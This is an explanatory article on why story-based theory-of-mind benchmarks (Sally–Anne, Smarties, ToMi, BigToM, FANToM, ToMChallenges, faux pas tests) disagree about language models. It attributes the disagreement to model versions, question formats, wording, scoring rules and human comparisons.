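# Why story-based benchmarks disagree about theory of mind in language models

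## How a story-based test of theory of mind works

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and emotions, to oneself and to others. In an example from OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a woman searches through her purse, and an onlooker concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. The onlooker sees her searching but has to infer what she wants and thinks. Psychologists speak of a "theory" because nobody can observe these mental states.

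The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978), which describes an experiment in which a chimpanzee watched films of a person in difficulty and chose photographs of the solution. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested children with a story in which someone moves an object while its owner is away.

Researchers now give stories of that kind to language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. A story-based benchmark is a set of written stories or dialogues with questions about what the characters think, know, want or feel. The model gets a score based on its answers.

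### Sally's marble and the Smarties box

Most benchmarks adapt one of two stories from child psychology, both of which depend on a character's false belief. The belief has to be false because, if a character is right about where her keys are, anyone who knows where they are can predict where she will look without considering what she believes. A prediction based on her belief differs from one based on the facts only when her belief is wrong.

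In the unexpected-transfer story, usually called the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. Children who hear the story have to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because she doesn't know that Anne moved it, but young children tend to say the box. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, a database entry that reprints the abstract of Wimmer and Perner's study, gives the results for their version. No child aged three to four pointed to the right place in both of the stories they saw. Among those aged four to six, 57% did, and among those aged six to nine, 86%. Forgetting explains little of this, since only about a fifth of the errors by children aged four to six came with a failure to remember where the object had started.

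In the unexpected-contents story, or Smarties test, a child sees a container that appears to hold Smarties, a brand of sweet, and says that Smarties are inside. The experimenter opens it to show pencils, closes it again, and asks what somebody who has not looked inside will think it contains. The right answer is Smarties. Sobel (2023) explains in *Growing out of your own mind* that the task also measures whether children can track how their own belief about the box changed.

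Text versions of the test mostly leave out that second use, because nobody has fooled the model. A character takes the child's place. In a story from *ToMChallenges* by Ma, Gao and Xu (2023), Neila finds a bag labelled "plate", opens it, discovers a vest, and closes it. Juanita then comes in and sees the bag. The model has to say what each woman expects to find.

A wrong answer to either story can have causes unrelated to beliefs. Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer, who are usually credited with the Smarties test, checked several such causes in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987). The children might have forgotten the facts, not seen why anyone would expect sweets, or misunderstood the question. But the younger three-year-olds still had trouble even when they remembered the facts, and after the experimenters had made the expectation more explicit and guarded against misreadings.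 With language models, right answers as well as wrong ones may have causes unrelated to beliefs.

### One story, three versions, four questions

*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) includes a kitchen version of the transfer story. Sally and Anne are in the kitchen, and the milk is in the fridge. After Sally leaves, Anne moves the milk to the pantry. This is the false-belief version, because Sally still thinks the milk is in the fridge.

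In the true-belief version, Sally stays while Anne moves the milk, so her belief is correct. In a longer version, Sally goes out, Anne moves the milk and goes out too, and Sally then comes back and learns where the milk is. Anne does not know that Sally has learned this.

Each version comes with the same four questions. These are the right answers:

| Question | Sally stays (true belief) | Sally leaves (false belief) | Sally leaves, then returns without Anne knowing (second-order false belief) |
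|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: where was the milk to begin with? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: where is the milk now? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order belief: where will Sally look for it? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order belief: where does Anne think Sally will look? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

The memory and reality questions check whether the model has followed the story, which requires no theory of mind. If it answers them correctly, a right answer about Sally is less likely to be luck. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) makes the same distinction between "fact" and "mind" questions, and divides the mind questions into true and false belief according to whether the character was present when the object moved.

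The order of a belief is the number of mental states nested inside one another. "Sally thinks" is first-order, and "Anne thinks Sally thinks" is second-order. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, Hi-ToM, with questions up to the fourth order. But a second-order question does not always need second-order reasoning. The two belief questions have different answers only in the third column of the table, so in the first two columns a model could ignore the words "Anne thinks" and still answer correctly.

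That column also depends on a convention. Nematzadeh and colleagues treat all containers as transparent, so that anyone who walks into the kitchen knows at once where the milk is, but the story itself contains no mention of this. A reader who did not know the convention could reasonably send Sally to the fridge, and the answer key would mark that reader wrong. (The convention would also spoil the classic Sally–Anne test, where Sally comes back into the room and still looks in the basket.)

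The true-belief version is a control for programs that answer belief questions by a fixed rule, without tracking what anyone believes. A "pantry program" answers every belief question with the place where the milk is now, and a "fridge program" answers with the place where it started. If both also get every memory and reality question right, each is correct in nine of the table's twelve cells, or 75%. On a benchmark containing only the three belief questions whose right answer is "fridge", the pantry program scores 0% and the fridge program scores 100%. Without true-belief controls, the fridge program therefore appears to understand other people's beliefs.

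This was a gap in the early work on language models. The psychologist Michal Kosinski argued in 2023 that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in newer models. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) pointed out that all of Kosinski's scenarios involved false beliefs. They wrote true-belief controls for the unexpected-contents stories by changing the label to match what was inside. They still mentioned the item from the original label, but in a way that would not mislead the character, for instance by having the character come in looking for it.

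A model that always names whatever is *not* in the container fails a control like that, but a model that simply repeats the label passes, because the label is the right answer in both the false-belief and true-belief stories. The control is therefore less effective for the Smarties test than for Sally and Anne, and a score on "false-belief tasks with controls" means slightly different things in the two cases.

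### From a model to a verdict

Researchers first have to decide how much preparation the model gets. In zero-shot testing, it gets no worked examples and no training on the benchmark. In fine-tuning, researchers train the model further on examples of the task before testing it. Shapira and colleagues tested 15 language models zero-shot. The networks that Nematzadeh and colleagues tested in 2018 were far smaller and could not have attempted the task untrained, so they learned from a training set of 10,000 examples. Success required more than 95% accuracy across the whole set of tasks, and none of the networks reached it.

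One of those networks usually got the second-order question right but often missed the first-order one, although people find second-order questions harder. The researchers suspected that the pattern of correct answers was the cause. The two stories in which Sally leaves look much alike, and the second-order answer is "fridge" in both, but the first-order answer differs. The researchers then made the first-order answers match too, which made some of them wrong. The network learned this partly false answer key more easily than the true one, and its typical accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Zero-shot testing avoids this effect of training on the benchmark, but the model may still have seen the stories, or close copies of them, in its original training data.

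To run a test, researchers choose the stories, word the questions, collect the answers, score them, average the scores, compare the average with human performance, and interpret the result.

The choice of stories partly determines what a benchmark tests. The stories may be template sentences about milk and pantries or long conversations, and they may cover beliefs alone or several of the seven kinds of mental state in ATOMS, a classification that many of these researchers use. The wording of the questions also varies. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" can be rewritten as a sentence to finish, "Anne thinks Sally will look in the…". Ma and colleagues put each of their questions in six forms, including multiple choice, true or false, and free completion, because earlier studies had used different tasks and prompts and reached opposite conclusions. The form also determines what the researchers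 collect, which might be a single letter or a paragraph of explanation.

A paragraph is harder to mark than a single-letter answer because it needs a human marker or a second program. Ma and colleagues built their marking program on GPT-4, a model they were also testing. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) looked at 49 papers that ran experiments on language models. Of these, 39 reported automatic measures such as accuracy, and 10 relied on human experts to judge the answers (some did both).

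Averaging scores can also hide what a model got wrong. The pantry program and the fridge program each reached 75%, and 50 of those percentage points came from memory and reality questions. Some benchmarks therefore use an all-correct score, which credits a story only if the model answers every linked question correctly. Under that rule, the same answers give each program one story out of three, or 33%.

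Whether 75% is a good score depends on how people do, and people make mistakes too. Even among Wimmer and Perner's oldest children, 14% failed at least one of two short stories. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared the models with a sample of 1,907 people. But Sarıtaş and colleagues found a comparison with human performance on the same task in only 17 of the 49 papers. Readers of the other 32 have to guess what a person would have scored.

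The last step is to draw a conclusion about the model from its score. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) write that this usually involves two inferences, first that a model that passes the Sally–Anne test can attribute false beliefs, and then that a model that can attribute false beliefs has theory of mind. They argue that neither inference is guaranteed to hold. A model might reach the right answers in a very different way from people, and researchers disagree about whether that should count, and more generally about whether the tests measure the ability they are meant to measure.

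Two benchmarks can differ at any of these steps, and a published conclusion depends on all of them, so it is not very surprising that the conclusions conflict. Hu and colleagues observe that the growing number of benchmarks has not led to agreement, and a year later *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) still describes results that vary across tasks and models.

Chen and colleagues think the results are inconsistent largely because theory of mind is too complex for a limited set of questions to capture. That seems to explain why the choice of stories matters so much, since a test about milk and a test about sarcasm may measure different abilities. It explains the two imaginary programs less well. Their answers never changed, yet the fridge program scored 33%, 75% or 100% depending on which questions counted and how. Some of the disagreement would presumably remain even if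 theory of mind were simple. The possible causes are different enough to examine one at a time, once it is clear how far apart the published results are.

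## The conflicting results

The dispute began with two papers. In October 2022, Maarten Sap and three colleagues concluded in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* that GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI in 2020, lacked theory of mind. In February 2023, Michal Kosinski suggested in *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that GPT-3's successors might have acquired it as a by-product of learning language.

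### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Sap and his colleagues tested GPT-3 on two existing benchmarks. SocialIQa describes everyday situations and offers three answers to a question about someone's motives, reactions or next steps. ToMi consists of Sally–Anne stories built from template sentences, and the answer choices are the object's original and final locations. They first gave GPT-3 worked examples, up to 35 for SocialIQa and up to 24 for ToMi.

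GPT-3's best score on SocialIQa was 55%, more than 30 points below people's. It scored 60% on ToMi's questions about what characters think, where guessing gives 50%. It scored between 90% and 100% on factual questions about the same stories, so it could track the events. In some of its mistakes, it confused one character with another. One SocialIQa item says that Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children, then asks what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is what Aubrey might want. On ToMi, after a few worked examples, it tended to name the object's latest location, much like the imaginary pantry program. The larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than the smaller ones, and the researchers doubted that size alone would solve the problem.

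According to the overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write new stories, so that models could not have memorised them. Of the 40 tasks, half were unexpected-contents stories and half were unexpected-transfer stories.

In one transfer task, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. The model has to complete two sentences. "The cat jumps out of the…" tests whether the model tracks where the cat is, and "John will look for the cat in the…" tests whether it tracks where John believes the cat is.

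Each task also has three true-belief controls. In one, John is there when Mark moves the cat. In another, Mark phones John and tells him about the move. In the last, Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the same basket. Kosinski then swapped the box and the basket in all four stories, which made eight stories with two prompts each. A model solved the task only if it completed all 16 prompts correctly. A model that guessed between "box" and "basket" would solve about one task in 65,000.

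The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, doing better on unexpected contents (90%) than on unexpected transfer (60%). Two older OpenAI models, davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023), each solved 20%, and the smallest models solved none. Kosinski compared these figures with the average results of children in 178 earlier studies and found that GPT-4 performed at the level of six-year-olds.

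That comparison is uneven because Kosinski's scoring was stricter than is usual in studies of people. If the 16 prompts in each task were independent, a model would have to get about 98% of them right to solve 75% of the tasks. They are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Still, GPT-4 was probably better at these questions than a child who gets three-quarters of ordinary false-belief questions right, though its score doesn't show how it arrived at the answers.

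The scores also changed as Kosinski revised the paper, so "Kosinski's result" can refer to any of several numbers. In an early version, which had no true-belief controls, davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks. Its score fell to 60% when Kosinski changed the stories on reviewers' advice, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% to 75%. The abstract of the August 2023 revision, which already describes the controls and the reversed stories, reports a score of 90% for GPT-4 and compares it with seven-year-olds. The final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports 75% and compares GPT-4 with six-year-olds.

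Both papers dealt with fairly simple mental states. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten statements about the characters' mental states and ten about facts, and asked language models and UK adults whether each statement was true or false. The adults saw one statement each and gave more than 29,000 answers in total. GPT-4 judged 89% of the mental-state statements correctly, compared with 90% for people. Flan-PaLM, a Google model, reached 84%, and GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing.

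The researchers counted the majority's answer to each statement as the human answer, so the 90% is not an average adult's score. One adult working alone would probably score lower, because when most people get a statement right, the mistakes of the rest aren't counted.

The abstract also makes the stronger claim that GPT-4 exceeds adults on "6th order" inferences. Street and colleagues count the reader's own mental state as the first order, so their sixth order is the fifth order in the usage introduced with Sally and Anne. GPT-4 gave 52 correct answers out of 56 (93%) and people gave 46 (82%), on only 14 statements, each tested under four conditions. The researchers' own statistical test showed no significant difference. One order lower, people scored significantly higher than GPT-4, 98% to 82%. Hu and colleagues nevertheless repeat the claim about the sixth order in their review.

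### When the models differ

Results like these can conflict because they concern different models, they come from different tests, or researchers interpret the same score differently. It helps to distinguish these causes, since results for different models may not contradict each other.

Sap's team and Kosinski disagree much less than their papers' titles suggest. Sap's team reported that GPT-3 fails and Kosinski reported that GPT-4 succeeds, so they can both be right. GPT-3 also does badly on Kosinski's final scoring, with the January 2022 version, davinci-002, solving 5% of the tasks.

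The best-known objection to Kosinski has a similar problem. The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that a model often got false-belief stories wrong after he made small changes to them. *Understanding Large Language Models* presents this result next to Kosinski's 75%, as most accounts do, but the 75% is GPT-4's score, and Ullman's failures came from GPT-3.5, the generation that includes davinci-003. The two researchers' results for davinci-003 are fairly close, since Kosinski's own controls lowered its score to 20%. Neither of Kosinski's figures shows what Ullman's examples imply for GPT-4.

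Even a model's name does not reliably identify what researchers tested. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, ran the same questions on GPT-4 in June 2023 and again in October, under the same version label. With an instruction to think step by step, its all-correct score was 26.6% in June and 14.8% in October. This drop is a good reason to report the month of testing as well as the model's name.

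### GPT-4 on several benchmarks

Differences between models cannot explain all of the disagreement, because researchers have also reached opposite conclusions about GPT-4. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues concluded in 2023 that it has "a very advanced theory of mind", as Hu and colleagues report. In the same year, Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4 and a dozen other models on conversations that characters join and leave, and wrote that theory of mind "has not yet emerged in any manner".

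In *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, Soubki and Rambow (2025) survey 16 benchmarks and list zero-shot scores from 26.6% to 89.5%. Each score is for the best model on that benchmark, which is not always GPT-4. Using GPT-4 throughout makes the comparison fairer, and two more benchmarks, BigToM and ToMBench, make this possible. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) built BigToM by having GPT-4 fill in story templates, as they describe in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. *ToMBench* (2024) covers tasks from false belief to faux pas, which are remarks that hurt or embarrass someone without the speaker realising it.

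| Test | GPT-4 version or test date | Answer format and scoring | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM, belief from what a character sees (Gandhi and colleagues) | March 2023 | two options, true- and false-belief versions both right | 97% | close to GPT-4 |
| Unexpected contents (Kosinski) | June 2023 | sentence completion, all 16 prompts right | 90% | no separate figure |
| Higher-order beliefs (Street and colleagues) | January 2024 | true or false | 89% | 90% (majority answers) |
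| BigToM, action from what a character sees (Gandhi and colleagues) | March 2023 | two options, both versions right | 79% | close to GPT-4 |
| *ToMBench* | November 2023 | four options | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| All 40 false-belief tasks (Kosinski) | June 2023 | sentence completion, all 16 prompts right | 75% | level with six-year-olds |
| Unexpected transfer (Kosinski) | June 2023 | sentence completion, all 16 prompts right | 60% | no separate figure |
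| BigToM, belief from what a character does (Gandhi and colleagues) | March 2023 | two options, both versions right | 40% | 82% true belief, 72% false belief, scored separately |
| FANToM (Kim and colleagues) | June 2023 | several formats, all linked questions right, step-by-step prompt | 26.6% | 87.5% (fewer question types) |
| FANToM (Kim and colleagues) | October 2023 | as above | 14.8% | 87.5% (fewer question types) |

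The scores range from 14.8% to 97%, but the order of the rows is not a reliable ranking of difficulty. A model that guesses would score 50% on Street and colleagues' statements, about 25% on ToMBench and on BigToM's paired score, and almost zero on Kosinski's tasks. The papers also use different stories, formats and scoring rules, any of which could explain a gap between two papers.

The three BigToM rows are easier to compare, because the model, the source of the stories, the number of options and the scoring rule stay the same. In one BigToM story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and doesn't in the other, and the model has to work out what she believes is in the pitcher. GPT-4 got both versions right 97% of the time (90% when the stories also stated the character's initial belief).

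In the hardest BigToM questions, the model has to infer what a character believes from what the character does. Mei, a pearl diver, spots an oyster that she thinks contains a pearl. An octopus opens it, reveals that it is empty and swims away, and Mei then dives down to collect the oyster. The story does not mention whether Mei saw the octopus, but her dive suggests that she still expects a pearl. On these questions GPT-4's score fell to 40%. People found them difficult too, and the researchers think some of the uncertainty is unavoidable, since a character might have learned the truth before acting. When the true-belief and false-belief versions were scored separately, GPT-4 got 86% on true beliefs, slightly above people's 82%, but only 53% on false beliefs, compared with 72% for people.

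Within one benchmark, changing what the model had to infer changed its score by 57 points. A single row of the table is therefore a nearly meaningless answer to the question of how good GPT-4 was at theory of mind in 2023.

### One score, several readings

GPT-4 scored about 75% on both Kosinski's tasks and ToMBench, yet the two papers reach nearly opposite conclusions. Much of the contrast comes from who GPT-4 is compared with. Kosinski compared it with children and saw signs that theory of mind might have emerged. *ToMBench* compares it with people who scored ten points higher and concludes that it falls short. The two scores do measure different things, since Kosinski's counts tasks with 16 correct answers and ToMBench's is an average over multiple-choice questions.

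The two papers also disagree about what success on false-belief questions shows. Kosinski treats these questions as the gold standard for testing theory of mind in people. GPT-4 outscored the human participants on ToMBench's false-belief questions, but the ToMBench researchers did not take this as evidence of human-level theory of mind, because they wanted a general ability that holds up across many tasks. By that criterion, even a perfect score on Kosinski's 40 tasks would not be enough.

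Others accept Kosinski's scores but question the explanation. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the journal that published Kosinski's study. They draw on Morgan's Canon, a principle from animal research that recommends explaining an animal's behaviour by a simpler psychological ability where one will do. They acknowledge that Kosinski's controls were meant to exclude simple rules of thumb, but want researchers to rule out other explanations too, such as associative learning, in which a model has merely learned which things tend to go together.

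Kosinski considered three explanations: that models recall the endings of similar stories, that they pick up on patterns in the language (or are lucky), and that they track what the characters believe. He thought the first two probably accounted for some of the answers, but that the controls and reversed stories made them less plausible as an account of GPT-4's whole performance. That seems right for crude methods, since anything like the fridge program would fail the controls. But a model that had learned a subtler pattern, for instance that people know about an event if the story puts them in the room or has someone tell them, might pass. It is not obvious whether that would be a trick or a piece of theory of mind, and running the same 40 tasks again would not help to decide.

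Researchers can also conclude that a score misrepresents what a model understands. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, GPT-4 struggled to detect faux pas, while LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, did better than people. Follow-up experiments suggested that GPT-4 understood the stories better than LLaMA2 did, despite its lower score. LLaMA2's success may have come from a bias towards saying that a character did not know something, which is the right answer in a faux pas story. The researchers attributed GPT-4's failures to reluctance to commit to a conclusion rather than to a failure to make the inference.

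### Models of 2025 and 2026

The scores for GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now out of date. In January 2026, Tong, Yue and colleagues tested 22 models on a much broader set of tasks in *CogToM*. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, whereas the best models of late 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. On the types of task used in earlier benchmarks, average accuracy across all the models, including the old ones, was between 90% and 100% for most questions, so these questions now hardly distinguish one good model from another.

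This removes some of the old disagreement, because nobody needs to argue about whether a current model can pass a plain Sally–Anne test. Some disagreement remains, though, because median accuracy on CogToM's questions about what characters perceive was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Results on BigToM are similarly split. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that three small models reach the ceiling on questions that require inferring a character's beliefs or actions from what she sees, a score that many much larger models from 2023 did not reach. On questions that require inferring beliefs from behaviour, the small models did worse with false beliefs than with true ones, as GPT-4 had.

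The evidence from more lifelike settings is less favourable. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) placed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in a simulated everyday situation where it had to work out what people meant and choose a suitable action. Its accuracy was low and did not differ significantly between first-order and second-order beliefs. The researchers concluded that it did not show abilities resembling theory of mind. This result is a good reason not to rely on question-and-answer tests alone, but it is weak evidence about larger or newer models. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so the gaps that CogToM found may also have narrowed since.

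## How the question is worded and the answer collected

The benchmarks compared so far differ in several ways at once, so some researchers have kept the stories fixed and changed only the question or the answer format. This changed one model's score by 62 points.

### One question in six formats

For *ToMChallenges*, Ma and colleagues wrote 30 variants of the Sally–Anne story and 30 of the Smarties story, changing the names, places and objects. In one Sally–Anne variant, Neila and Juanita find a towel in a closet in the attic. Juanita leaves, and Neila moves the towel to a cabinet. There are six questions: where the towel is, where it was before, where each woman will look for it, and where each thinks the other will look.

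Every question comes in six formats. Here is the one about where Neila thinks Juanita will look when she comes back, to which the right answer is the closet:

| Format | What the model has to do after reading the story |
|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | Supply the missing word in "Neila would think Juanita would look for the towel in the …" |
| Multiple choice | Answer "Where would Neila think Juanita would look for the towel?" by choosing A (cabinet) or B (closet) |
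| True or false | Judge two statements, one that Juanita would look in the cabinet and one that she would look in the closet |
| True or false with reasoning | Reason through the same two statements step by step, then judge them |
| Question and answer | Answer the multiple-choice question without seeing any options |
| Text completion | Continue a paragraph that breaks off just before the name of the place |

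The true-or-false statements, as printed in the paper, leave out what Neila thinks, so they are not quite the same question. The answer is still the closet, but a model can reach it without considering Neila.

Ma and colleagues tested three OpenAI models: davinci-003 from 2022, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 from 2023. The table gives the average accuracy over all six questions, first for the Sally–Anne stories and then for the Smarties stories.

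| Format | davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 61% / 78% | 93% / 96% | 99% / 88% |
| Multiple choice | 50% / 84% | 82% / 95% | 91% / 88% |
| True or false | 50% / 33% | 65% / 46% | 100% / 92% |
| True or false with reasoning | 50% / 44% | 57% / 34% | 99% / 92% |
| Question and answer | 50% / 79% | 68% / 37% | 84% / 90% |
| Text completion | 72% / 85% | 92% / 78% | 92% / 84% |

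No format is easiest for every model. GPT-4 did best on true-or-false questions, which were one of the worst formats for the two older models. The ranking of the models also depends on the format. On the Smarties stories, GPT-3.5-turbo beat GPT-4 by 8 points when the models filled in a blank but lost by 53 when they answered an open question. Reasoning step by step lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's scores, though the researchers capped those answers at 100 tokens (about 75 words), which may have cut some of the reasoning short.

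In the four formats where davinci-003 scored 50%, it got exactly three of the six Sally–Anne questions right for every one of the 30 stories. It was nearly perfect on where the towel is, where it was, and where Neila, who moved it, will look, so the three it missed must almost always have been the ones that involve a false belief. The pantry program, which always names the object's current location when asked about a belief, would get the same score. But davinci-003 scored 72% when it had to continue a paragraph, so it must have got some of the false-belief questions right. Whether the model seems able to handle false beliefs at all therefore depends on the format.

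Davinci-003 did better here at finishing sentences than at answering questions. This may explain a little of the gap between the results of Sap's team, who asked GPT-3 questions, and those of Kosinski, who had models finish sentences. The difference between the models they tested probably matters more.

Ma and colleagues then read the wrong answers from the two most open-ended formats, question-and-answer and text completion. In some, the model made the mistake a young child makes, such as saying Juanita would look in the cabinet. In others, it was too cautious and replied that the story does not reveal where Juanita would look. In a third group, it invented a detail, such as a note in a backpack.

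On the Sally–Anne stories, 136 of davinci-003's 140 errors were the child's mistake. None of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors on the Smarties stories was the child's mistake; 114 were over-cautious and 38 were inventions. It scored 95% when it had to choose between two options, so its 37% on open questions reflects its willingness to answer more than its grasp of the story. Over-caution also accounted for 28 of GPT-4's 43 errors on the Sally–Anne stories.

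Some of the errors may come from the wording of the question. The belief questions for the Smarties stories start with "After Juanita opened the bag" and then ask what she would expect to find in it. The answer key gives "a plate", because of the label. But someone who has opened the bag can see that it contains a vest, so a model that took the question literally would be marked wrong.

The order of the options also affects some models' answers. In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models false-belief questions with two options, then repeated them with the options rearranged. Most models usually gave the same answer, but two small ones, Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b, often changed theirs.

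### "Thinks" and "looks for"

Changing a few words can also shift the answer. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote 12 stories in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and goes to the kitchen, and Anna moves the book to a basket while he is away. In the true-belief version, Sean watches her move it before he leaves. Half of the passages end with a sentence like "Sean thinks the book is in the…", and half with one like "Sean goes to get the book from the…".

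A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The researchers compared the probabilities that GPT-3 (the davinci-002 version) assigned to "box" and "basket" and counted the more probable word as its answer. GPT-3 was right 74.5% of the time by this measure and 73.4% of the time when it generated the next word itself, so the choice of method made little difference.

The ending mattered more. GPT-3 leaned towards the box, where the book started out, when the ending used "thinks", and towards the basket, where the book really was, when it used "goes to get". This happened whether or not Sean had seen the move, though that also had some effect on the answer.

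The word "thinks" therefore makes false-belief stories easier for such a model and true-belief stories harder. A benchmark with only false-belief stories that always used "thinks" would overstate its ability. Kosinski's transfer stories end instead with "John will look for the cat in the…". If the models in that study shared GPT-3's tendency, this ending made the false-belief stories harder for them and the true-belief controls easier.

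Trott and a partly new team studied the effect again in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They ran the same 192 passages on 41 models that anyone can download, from five families including Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. They also reanalysed 613 people's answers from the first study to see whether the ending had swayed them too.

The researchers estimated the effect of the wording with a logistic regression, which separates the influence of each feature of a passage on the odds of an answer. For people, the coefficient was −1.02 (the minus sign only reflects how the researchers coded the endings), so "thinks" multiplied the odds of the starting location by about 2.8. If people were evenly split between box and basket with the other ending, then with "thinks" about 73% would choose the box.

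The median model had a coefficient of −1.08, which is almost the same. The mean was larger in magnitude, at −1.6, because a few models were very sensitive to the ending, one with a coefficient of −11.67. At least one model was affected in the opposite direction. People were at the 49th percentile of the models, so by this measure they were about as sensitive to the ending as a typical model.

The proposed explanation comes from linguistics. "Know" is a factive verb, so "Sean knows the book is in the box" implies that the book is there. "Think" is non-factive and carries no such implication. Some linguists argue that "Sean thinks the book is in the box" even weakly suggests that the book isn't there, an effect they call an anti-presupposition. A reader who picks up on this will expect Sean to be wrong. Since people often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or false, a model could learn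 the association from text alone.

If that is right, a model that reacts to "thinks" has learned something true about how people talk. This would fit the finding that the effect was stronger in larger models. Each tenfold increase in size made the coefficient about 2 points more negative and raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. The researchers ran seven more models, most of them with around 70 billion parameters, and the ending had a significant effect on all of them. So sensitivity to wording does not go away as models grow.

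The two endings lead to different answers, but the experiment does not show how much of the difference is due to the word "thinks", because the endings also differ in other ways. The first study's sample passage ends with "goes to get the book from the…", which may itself favor the book's real location, because you can only get a book from the place where it is. The second paper gives the ending as "looks for the book in the…", which is more neutral.

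The team also compared formats. For 21 models trained to follow instructions, they turned the unfinished sentence into a question, such as "Where does David think the wine is?" Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve. These changes were much smaller than those in *ToMChallenges*. One likely reason is that the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer, "David thinks the wine is in the…", and compared only the two locations, so the models could not decline, hedge or invent details.

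### GPT-4 and the faux pas question

Caution also seems to explain GPT-4's trouble with faux pas in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024). *Stunning AI discovery* (Dolan, 2024), a news report with an interview, describes the study's five tests: false beliefs, irony, faux pas, hints, and "strange stories", in which the reader has to explain why a character says or does something odd. Each model took each test in 15 separate sessions. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better than people on irony, hints and strange stories.

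Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) give a typical faux pas story in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*. Helen's husband is planning a surprise party for her and has told her friend Sarah to keep it secret. The day before the party, Helen is visiting when Sarah spills coffee on a dress and blurts out that she was going to wear it to Helen's party. The reader has to say whether anyone said something awkward and whether Sarah remembered that the party was a surprise.

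Strachan's main analysis focused on the second kind of question, about whether the speaker knew of or remembered the problem. The right answer is always no, because a remark made knowingly would be cruel rather than clumsy. According to Holl-Etten and colleagues, GPT-4 scored about 60% and people about 90%. GPT-4 could usually tell that the remark might hurt someone, but it often would not say that the speaker was unaware of the problem.

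The researchers marked an answer wrong if it mentioned the right explanation without committing to it. When they also accepted uncertain answers, the scores improved only slightly. Rewording the question made a much bigger difference. When they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered perfectly.

This is why the researchers blamed GPT-4's tendency to avoid committing to an answer, which may come from measures to stop it from making things up. The rewording supports their view, since a model that could not tell what Sarah remembered would not get every story right just because it was asked about likelihood. But a model that always answered that the speaker didn't know, as LLaMA2 may have done, would also get every story right. To rule this out, researchers need stories in which the speaker did know, so Strachan's team also altered the stories.

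GPT-4's caution is not obviously a mistake here either. The story about Helen does not state that Sarah forgot, and a lawyer might well refuse to say that she did. Most readers assume she forgot because they take the question to be about the most reasonable explanation. GPT-4 seems to have applied a higher standard of proof, and the original question didn't specify which standard to use.

Holl-Etten and colleagues had similar trouble in a pilot test, where the models tended to give several possible answers. For their main test, in November 2023, they told the models to choose the single most likely answer, keep it brief, and put themselves in the characters' shoes. GPT-4 scored 92% on faux pas stories, close to the 95% that another study had found for adults.

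The instructions may not explain the whole rise from 60% to 92%, because the two studies differ in other ways. Holl-Etten and colleagues used a different version of the test, with six scored questions per story. They recorded hedging separately instead of marking it as an error, and their version of GPT-4 may have been newer. Even with the instructions, GPT-4 still hedged with words like "maybe" in up to 42% of its answers.

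Results also disagree on the test of hints. Strachan's team found that GPT-4 was right almost every time, but Holl-Etten and colleagues cite a study by Brunet-Gouet and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored only about 67%. In that study, GPT-3.5's score rose from 40–45% to 60–80% when it received extra cues or direct questions about what the characters intended. GPT-3.5 often gave several interpretations, including the right one. A marker then has to decide whether to count the answer as correct, which a more pointed question avoids.

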